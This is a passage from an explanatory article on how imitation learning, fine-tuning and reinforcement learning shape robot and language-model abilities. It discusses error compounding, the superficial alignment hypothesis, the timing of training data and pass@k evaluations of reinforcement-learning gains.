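A model can also learn to tell good work from bad and produce good work on request. If the chess records had included player ratings, a user could have asked for a 2500-rated player's moves, and the model would have imitated the strongest games in the data instead of a mixture. Zhang and colleagues left the ratings out, so their experiment doesn't test this. Prompting a language model to write like a leading specialist is a looser version of the same method.

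Conditioning on quality can raise a model's performance from the average of its data to the best of it, but the data contains little that would help the model go further. A model trained on human play has no 4000-rated games to imitate, so if asked for one it must work out what such play would look like. This requires the kind of generalisation on which Abreu and colleagues got their weakest results.

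These replies show that a model can exceed the best individual in its data, because a corpus can contain more knowledge than any one of its authors. They don't show that a model can go far beyond what those authors knew between them. A model could also learn to predict superhuman work if the corpus included it, but something would first have to produce that work, and reinforcement learning is the usual candidate.

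### How small mistakes compound

The second argument is older and comes from work on behaviour cloning in robotics. A robot copies a task of T steps, say 100. In situations like those the demonstrator was in, it chooses the wrong action with probability ε, say 0.01.

If every mistake spoils only the step on which it happens, the robot gets εT = 1 step wrong on average.

Now suppose the first mistake puts the robot somewhere that no demonstration covered, and everything it does from then on is wrong. It has made no mistake after t steps with probability (1 − ε)^t, so step t goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. For small values this is about εt. Adding it up over the whole task gives

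ε(1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ εT²/2.

The square appears because a longer task gives the robot more chances to slip and leaves more steps to go wrong after each slip. With these numbers, the approximation gives 50 wrong steps, but the exact sum is 37 because the approximation overstates the chance that the robot has already slipped by the later steps of a long task.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the robot recovers at once (εT) | Wrong steps if it never recovers (exact) | Upper bound (εT²) |
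| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Ross and Bagnell proved the upper bound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it and point out that some tasks reach it. This can happen because ε is an average over the whole task. A robot with ε = 0.01 might always get the first of 100 steps wrong and copy the other 99 perfectly. A test on the demonstrator's recordings would show 99 per cent accuracy, even though the robot, acting alone, may never recover from its first mistake and so get all 100 steps wrong.

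Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer first trains a robot on demonstrations and then lets it act. An expert records what the robot should have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds these corrections to the original data, retrains the robot on all of it, and repeats the process. After a few rounds, the data includes the robot's typical mistakes and how to recover from them.

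With enough rounds, the number of extra wrong steps grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches and u is the most wrong steps a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is about 5, and the example gives about 5 wrong steps instead of up to 100. But if the robot drops a glass, even an expert can't undo it, so u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before.

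DAgger is still imitation, since nobody scores the robot's results, but its corrections exist only because a robot acted. The same is true of the recordings of NEO's own attempts that 1X plans to add to pretraining.

### LeCun's version for language models

A language model also works step by step, adding each token to the text and then reading its own output to choose the next. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, concluded in a Harvard lecture in March 2024 that models of this kind "are doomed". In the slides, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, defines an error rate (ε here) as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

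P(correct) = (1 − ε)^n.

With a per-token error rate of ε = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens, or about every 700 if ε is 0.001. A model would need an ε of about 0.0007 per cent to have an even chance of writing 100,000 correct tokens. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

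The formula is correct only if every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Miranda disputes all three assumptions for real systems. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption. Fridman suggested that a model trained on mostly sensible text might move back towards the truth after an error.

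Miranda proposes a model in which the writer can go off track and come back. If the writer has a 1 per cent chance of going off track at each token, and a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each token once it has, it spends about 9 per cent of its time off track, whether it writes 1,000 tokens or 100,000. A program that checks each step of a mathematical proof makes recovery easier still, because the writer can discard a bad step and try again. Miranda suggests comparing the two formulas with real success rates at different lengths but reports no results.

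LeCun's definition of an error is also a problem. If an answer can still count as correct when the model makes a mistake and later fixes it, ε is tiny, because almost no single token rules out a correct answer. The model can nearly always say it was wrong and start again. If such an answer counts as incorrect, ε may be large, but the formula then measures whether the model ever makes a mistake, which matters much less to someone who needs the final result. A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a LessWrong post, adds that text can differ from the training data without being false or incoherent.

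Results since 2024 have gone against LeCun's conclusion. His slides listed reasoning and mathematics among the things these models weren't good for. In a later debate reported by The Decoder, his opponent pointed out that current models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. These solutions take many steps, and the models still write them one token at a time, so they didn't need the redesign LeCun thought necessary. But this doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough, because reinforcement learning may have taught those models much of their ability to notice and repair mistakes.

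### When imitation holds up over long tasks

Does the squared cost apply to every model that learns from recordings? Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it doesn't. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models minimise in pretraining, and find conditions under which longer tasks need no extra demonstrations:

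- Some setting of the model's weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly.
- The model uses the same weights at every step, as language models do.
- The total reward for the task stays within a fixed range, for instance because someone scores the finished job once.

The older analysis starts with the error rate per step and works out how much damage each error might do. Foster and colleagues instead look at the probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a complete run. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, this probability shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of complete demonstrations, whatever their length. A copy that departs in one run out of fifty loses at most a fiftieth of the available reward, even if it fails completely in that run. If every step earns a reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to T, the number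 of steps, but no longer with its square.

They also prove that, under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections during practice, as DAgger does, can't in general improve this growth with task length. DAgger can still help in particular cases, for example when the early part of a task is hard to copy but its mistakes are easy to correct later.

The conditions fit real text only loosely. Writers don't always respond to a passage in the same way, and when demonstrators vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length if every step earns a reward. No model exactly reproduces everyone who writes on the web either, and some kinds of mismatch also bring back the dependence on length. Foster and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model had to close brackets in the right order. It did worse on longer sequences, apparently because the demonstrator's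 behaviour itself became more complex. But error did not increase significantly with longer runs in a simulated walking task or an Atari game.

### Why robots are a harder case

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains why guarantees of this kind don't, in general, carry over to robots. A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can match the writer's choice exactly. A robot's joint angle or force will almost never equal the demonstrator's exactly. More data shrinks the difference, but by a measure that counts only exact matches, the robot is still wrong at almost every step. Earlier guarantees, including those of Foster and colleagues, depend on measures that are just as strict. Rounding the angles to a fixed list makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can then grow in the same way.

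These small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks that look easy, in which the demonstrator moves smoothly and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. A copy that also responds smoothly and predictably can still end up with an error at least proportional to 1.05^T, up to a cap, which is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. If disturbances grow by themselves, as they do when someone balances a broom on one hand, the factor can be 2^T, or about a million after 20 steps. The result for unstable systems holds for any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, including reinforcement learning from recordings without further practice.

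Competent demonstrations can leave out information that a robot needs to correct its mistakes. Suppose a robot learns to reverse a vehicle from recordings taken inside the cab, and the driver always reverses in a perfectly straight line. The recordings don't show whether the vehicle has a trailer. If it drifts, the driver should turn the wheel one way without a trailer, but should first turn it the other way with one. Whichever correction the robot learns will make the drift worse in one of the two cases. More recordings of perfectly straight reversing won't help, because they leave out the same information.

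In simulations of one of these constructed systems, ordinary behaviour cloning got worse at the task during training even as its prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell. A developer who watched only that error would think training was going well. Random movements did better than every learned controller, because the system settled down when left mostly alone. The example is artificial, but the gap between loss and ability is wider than any in language modelling.

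These are worst cases that a given robot may never meet. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, yet its errors didn't grow noticeably with the length of the run. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways around the problem when the physical system is stable. One is action chunking, in which the robot commits to several movements before looking again, so its small errors have less chance to feed back into its decisions. In their simulations, this stopped the exponential growth in errors. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually refining random noise and so doesn't always respond the same way to the same situation. Many robot developers already use both, usually for other reasons.

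Ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path, even in some systems that would be unstable without the demonstrator's control. A demonstrator could produce such data by disturbing the robot's movements and then correcting them. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies this approach together with chunking.

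Text has several advantages besides its finite list of tokens. The effect of writing a word is fully predictable, because the word is just added to the page. The effect of pushing a cup depends on how the cup responds, and the exponential results depend on the robot having no model of that response. The web also records people correcting one another, in errata, code reviews and forum arguments, while a company that collects robot demonstrations may discard the failed ones. And a language model can withdraw a bad sentence before anyone acts on it, whereas a robot that spills something can't undo it. Despite his doubts about language models, LeCun made a similar distinction in his slides, where he wrote that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data.

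This is a serious problem for a robot that learns only from a few hundred clean demonstrations, but less clearly one for pretraining on physical data. The theorems assume that demonstrations are the robot's only source of information about how the world responds to its actions. A model that had already learned this from other recordings, including failures and recoveries, could rule out the wrong corrections before it saw any demonstrations. Web video contains many dropped plates and second attempts, and this is a better argument for pretraining than 1X's slogan. But a robot would still have to work out which motor commands produce the recoveries it has seen.

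## What fine-tuning can and cannot add to a language model

Researchers can test whether important data can arrive late in training more easily on language models than on robots. They can pretrain a small model several times, change only the stage at which one dataset enters, and score the results automatically. Text also avoids the problem of slightly wrong joint angles, so if late training fails, the cause is more likely to be the training itself.

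### Small steps from the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning on examples adjusts the weights in small steps, using the same calculation as pretraining. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of each step. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones and usually takes smaller steps. In the NVIDIA study *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters at a learning rate of up to 0.0003, then fine-tuned it at 0.000005, one-sixtieth of that maximum. Some developers limit the change further with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones.

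Small steps tend to favour abilities that the model already has. A toy network analysed by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, gives one reason. In a simplified version with a single feature (an internal pattern the network can use), the strength of the feature is the product of two weights, a and b. If the task needs a strength of 1, training changes the weights at these rates:

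rate of change of a ∝ (1 − ab) × b

rate of change of b ∝ (1 − ab) × a

If both weights are zero, both rates are zero, and the feature never appears, however long fine-tuning lasts. If the weights are equal but tiny, the feature grows very slowly at first. A feature that starts at a thousandth of its target strength takes about four times as long to reach 90 per cent of that target as one that starts at half.

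Real networks aren't linear like this one, and their unused features are rarely at exactly zero. Pretraining also starts with weak features and overcomes the slow start with a huge number of steps. So the example explains why building a new ability late is slow, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues went further in *LIMA* (2023). They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training a base model to behave like a helpful assistant) teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with varied prompts but a consistent style of response. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better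 than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, according to an expert's summary quoted in *OpenScholar* (2024).

That is a lot to get from 1,000 examples. But GPT-4 won the other 57 per cent, and judges may respond to tone and layout as well as knowledge. The comparison also couldn't show whether a model can learn a new ability during fine-tuning, because the examples weren't meant to teach one.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sorts later support for the hypothesis into three groups. Some researchers adapted models to hard tasks with few examples, some changed only a few weights, and others used just a well-designed prompt. These are different measures of how little a model needs, and the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format" precisely enough to choose between them. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic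 information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In those terms, the question is roughly how much information someone has to add to a pretrained model before it can do a given task.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier studies for showing that shallow methods work to some extent without measuring how much of alignment is shallow. The hypothesis remains plausible for tone and format. Researchers have tested it more directly for facts and reasoning.

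### A hundred thousand invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each of them six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They pretrained small models on biographies of all of them until the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose answers were all in the pretraining biographies.

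In other runs they varied the wording of the biographies or mixed the questions into pretraining.

| Biographies in pretraining | When the questions entered | Correct answers about the other half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per person | Fine-tuning | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, same order of facts | Fine-tuning | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five random orders | Fine-tuning | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and reordered | Fine-tuning | 96.6% |
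| One per person | Pretraining | 86.6% |

More than half of the 9.7 per cent accuracy came from birth dates, which always appeared directly after the person's name. Using a larger model and training it on the biographies 1,350 times didn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning could teach the models the answers they were shown, but not how to find the answers they weren't shown.

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date, city and university. A question gives only the person's name,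 which isn't enough for the model to recall the employer. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, classifiers could read nearly all six facts before the text had mentioned any of them.

This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can come too late, but it concerns the form of the data more than its presence, since the facts were in every model's pretraining data. The questions didn't have to come early either, because varied biographies followed by late questions gave the highest score in the table. The run with early questions was also unusual. Four-fifths of its training entries were questions and answers, and the model memorised those answers before it connected them with the biographies. Its accuracy fell to 77.7 per cent when a language model wrote the biographies in a more natural style.

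The models were small and trained only on invented biographies. Models trained on web text should be less brittle, since the web describes most things in many ways. Varied biographies of some people even helped the models answer questions about people who had only one. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should reword rare but important material before pretraining, since fine-tuning often comes too late to fix the problem. The experiment leaves open whether a long second round of pretraining on reworded biographies could fix it.

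### Worked solutions in pretraining

A general system has to reason as well as recall facts. Akter and colleagues pretrained four versions of their model on a trillion tokens each. One version had no dedicated reasoning data. In the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science. They then fine-tuned all four on further worked solutions. They also fine-tuned the version without reasoning data on twice as much data to see whether it could catch up.

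| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Double | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | Standard | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse set | Standard | 46.7 |
| Both sets | Standard | 51.0 |

Doubling the data raised the first model's score by 7.4 points, by the study's own count, but left it 3.3 points behind the weakest of the others and 17 behind the best. After reinforcement learning, the best model led a version without early reasoning data by about 19 points. (The paper also claims a 39.32 per cent improvement on AIME, a mathematics competition, but the scores in its own table give a gain of about 25 points.)

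Akter and colleagues say this proves that fine-tuning can't compensate for a weak foundation, but the experiment doesn't prove that, because the models saw very different amounts of reasoning data. The early-exposure models got 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. The high-quality solutions averaged a little over 10,000 tokens, so 4.8 million fine-tuning samples of that length would add roughly 50 billion more. Even with twice the fine-tuning, the late-only model would have seen about 100 billion tokens of reasoning data, against 250 billion for the early-exposure models. Another doubling might well have closed the gap with the weakest of them, though the 17-point gap would be harder to close.

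More fine-tuning data doesn't always help. Doubling a fine-tuning set of mixed quality barely changed the average score and lowered the mathematics score by nearly five points. Adding a small amount of high-quality solutions to another set helped slightly. The study recommends broad, varied reasoning data in pretraining and a smaller, higher-quality set afterwards. NVIDIA ran all these tests itself, and few university groups could repeat them because each pretraining run used 512 processors.

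### Early, late or both

Three studies from 2026 examine timing more closely, with smaller models. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested whether to include specialised data, normally saved for fine-tuning, in pretraining as well. The study comes from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. The researchers used three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, containing chemistry text, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. They pretrained some one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text alone. For others, one specialised dataset made up as much as 5 per cent of the pretraining tokens, enough to repeat it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the specialised dataset until results stopped improving.

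Early exposure lowered the final loss by 0.8 per cent for chemistry, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 2.0 per cent for music. These differences are small, but on music the mixed model needed 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens to match the best result of the model that saw music only in fine-tuning. Early exposure also raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by up to six percentage points. On proofs, the billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a model three times its size that had seen proofs only in fine-tuning.

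Their explanation is overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. In fine-tuning, results on held-out data began to worsen after about five passes through the examples. When they mixed the same examples into general text during pretraining, the model could see them dozens of times before that happened. But a dataset of 30 million tokens worked better when they added it only in the last tenth of pretraining, because starting earlier repeated it too often. A dataset of 3 million tokens was repeated too often even then. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* likewise advises developers to save scarce data for the end.

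All the models in that comparison were also fine-tuned, so it shows the value of early exposure in addition to late training, not as a replacement for it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off between the two in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They gave each model exactly one pass over a body of music data, split between pretraining and a later stage. Models that saw all the data in the later stage did best immediately after it. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen some of the music data during pretraining retained more of what they had learned about music.

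So the best timing depends on what happens to the model next. Sinha's "from step zero" rule suits a company that plans several more rounds of training better than one that wants to use the model immediately. Feng and colleagues measured only prediction loss, and their main experiments used models with 135 million parameters, so the right split for a large model is still unknown.

### What late training costs

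Forgetting happens because fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other things, while the loss measures only performance on the new examples. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some general text back in. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help with the new skill. In their small models, it sometimes helped as much as having 1.87 times more data for that skill. But replay doesn't fully replace early exposure. On music, Baek and colleagues got better results from a model that had early exposure and no replay than from one that had only late exposure, with replay.

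Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined a different problem, fine-tuning on new facts, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

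The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than ones it already partly knew, and learning them made its other answers less accurate. When the training set contained only unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5 per cent if training stopped at the best point but 25.8 per cent after 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole set. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Stopping early avoided most of this harm, but mainly because the model hadn't yet learned most of the new facts.

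*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier work that describes one likely mechanism. After a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of that answer in unrelated contexts. The training format may have made this worse. Gekhman and colleagues presented facts as short questions and answers, and the biography experiments suggest that models store a fact poorly when they see it in only one wording. Teaching the same facts through varied text, mixed with general text, might do less harm.

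More pretraining doesn't necessarily make a model easier to adapt later. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version did no better than one with half as much pretraining.

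They traced this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of much smaller models, it did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. The damage from fine-tuning grew in a similar way. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage but could also leave the model worse at the new task.

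OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter at that point, far more than the 20 the Chinchilla team recommended. A 7-billion-parameter version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter, so the problem may mainly affect small models with very long pretraining. Companies like to run such models on cheap hardware, and a company that plans to fine-tune one on its own data can't assume that the most heavily pretrained model is the best starting point.

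### Languages and skills that developers added late

Despite these drawbacks, developers have added a great deal to finished models. Google made Minerva in 2022 by training its PaLM model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The largest PaLM solved 8.8 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and the largest Minerva solved 33.6 per cent. This extra training used 26 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of the 780 billion in PaLM's pretraining, and roughly 8 × 10^22 operations, about a seventh of the number used in Chinchilla's pretraining.

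Meta built Code Llama in 2023 by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. This added a quarter to the 2 trillion tokens used in the original training. The smallest model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from about 12 to 33.5 per cent.

Adding a new language can take less data. Basque makes up only 0.035 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In 2024 researchers in the Basque Country further trained Llama 2 on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque, equal to about 0.2 per cent of its original data. The largest of the resulting Latxa models scored about 25 points higher on Basque tests than the Llama 2 model it came from. Kotha and Liang further trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying general text alongside the Basque raised accuracy on a Basque common-sense test by 2 per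 cent.

Someone who thinks fine-tuning can't add general ability would answer that none of these abilities was entirely new. PaLM's pretraining had included some mathematics and Llama 2's some code, and both models had learned a great deal about language. Baek and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a small model for translating English into Japanese. They varied the share of Japanese in its pretraining and then fine-tuned it on translated sentences. Saving all the translations for fine-tuning made the final loss about 2 per cent higher when Japanese made up a tenth of the general text, and about 5 per cent higher when it made up a thousandth. The increase levelled off at about that point. Leaving the translations until fine-tuning was therefore less effective, especially when Japanese was less familiar to the model, but it didn't fail. However, a small difference in loss can correspond to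 a larger difference in ability, and the researchers had a billion tokens of translations, far more than a small set of examples.

### When fine-tuning becomes pretraining

No number of tokens separates fine-tuning from pretraining. Researchers often call training like Minerva's "continued pretraining", yet its 26 billion tokens were probably a smaller share of the original data than NVIDIA's fine-tuning set, which was about 5 per cent by the estimate above. Baek and colleagues describe a continuum between the two, where the right choice depends on how much specialised data a developer has and how unusual it is.

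Pretraining and fine-tuning differ in more than the amount of data. Pretraining usually ends by lowering the learning rate almost to zero. Fine-tuning then raises it again and discards the optimiser's state, a record of recent changes to the weights that helps to set the next ones. Kotha and Liang compared this restart with a single continuous run, in which the specialised data still came last but the learning rate dropped only once, at the end. To match the continuous run, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 times as much data for instruction following, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 9.9 times as much for code.

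Much of fine-tuning's disadvantage in that experiment therefore came from restarting training, not from introducing the specialised data late. Moving some of that data into the earlier stage improved results further for mathematics and instructions, but not for code. The models had only 150 million parameters and trained on only 4 million tokens of specialised data, so the ratios may not hold for larger models. Kotha and Liang still ask developers to publish checkpoints from before the final drop in the learning rate, along with the optimiser's state, so that others can continue the original training instead of restarting it.

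A short round of fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, with nothing else mixed in, can quickly change a language model's manner but is a poor way to give it new knowledge. Developers have taught finished models much more by training them on billions of extra tokens, though early exposure would probably have been more efficient. The language evidence supports Sinha's preference for early data when there is enough of it, but it doesn't support the word "can't" in Børnich's slogan. It also doesn't show how many hours of robot recordings would correspond to a billion tokens of Basque, or whether a model that has never sensed force has even the weak features that late training could strengthen.

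## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add

Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy, only a way to score attempts. With language models, developers mostly use it on problems whose answers a program can check, either by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests.

### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) repeats three steps:

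1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program scores each solution, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Training makes the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely.

How hard training pushes on each solution depends on how unusual its score was:

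advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one solution is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. The program usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

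If all 16 solutions are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although these are the problems on which it most needs to improve. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt gets at least one right answer in 56 per cent of groups of 16, but a model with a 0.1 per cent chance does so in only 1.6 per cent. A network with random weights would write gibberish and fail every time, which is why developers start from a pretrained model.

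In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a base model could gain from this method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. It earned points for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when the most common of 16 answers was used. During training the model also began to write much longer solutions, check its work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this.

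R1-Zero's base model had 671 billion parameters and had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says this material helped the model produce plausible solutions that could be selected through reinforcement learning. It also acknowledges that some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

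### Counting successes over many attempts

A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it came to solve more reliably the ones it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

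pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, all 64 attempts fail with probability 0.95^64, or about 4 per cent, so the model's pass@64 is about 96 per cent.

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

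Training that raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5 to 90 per cent greatly increases pass@1 but barely changes pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. Pass@64 can even fall. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent, while its average pass@64 drops from 96 to 50 per cent.

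Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the base models they started from, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range, and that training had narrowed that range.

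A model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was valid. Guessing is also very unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similar results from a small experiment on 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got right only after reinforcement learning. Given up to 64 attempts, the base model solved all of them.

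But a correct solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless something can pick it out. Reliability is also a large part of what people mean by ability. They wouldn't say that a student who gets a proof right once in 1,000 tries can do it. Yue and colleagues' result matters more for how far reinforcement learning can go, because a method that only redistributes probability among existing solutions will eventually have none left to make more likely.

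### The replies to Yue

A team at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too focused on mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture that also included code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems the starting model never solved in any of the attempts they gave it, and that it improved most on the tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

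Independent tests since then have found little of this in mathematics and physics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Each model tried every problem eight times. Yang divided the change in single-attempt scores into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong all eight times. The third part, after subtracting the reverse cases, never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of those successes held up when the models tried again or someone read the solutions. At the token limit used in its training, the ProRL model's entire gain on physics came from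 finishing in time.

Yang's results don't rule out ProRL's claim, because they don't cover logic puzzles. The starting models in this comparison could also already reason at length, so they had less left to learn than an ordinary base model. However, a problem counted as unsolved after only eight failed attempts, which should have made new abilities easy to find.

Experiments with small models suggest when reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on invented word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems of different lengths. On problems as long as those in pretraining, it raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base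 model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems too, by as much as 42 points. Training on much harder problems helped far less because the model rarely solved them. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, so guessing doesn't explain the gains.

A second experiment in the study tested the effect of leaving data out of pretraining. The researchers set the same kind of arithmetic problem in different stories, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. If the second kind of story made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1 per cent, reinforcement learning couldn't teach the model to handle it. If it made up 1 per cent, all of it simple two-operation examples, the model learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. This partly supports Sinha's demand for early data. But very little was needed,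 and Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found that adding a mid-training stage worked better on the hardest problems than spending the same computing power on reinforcement learning alone.

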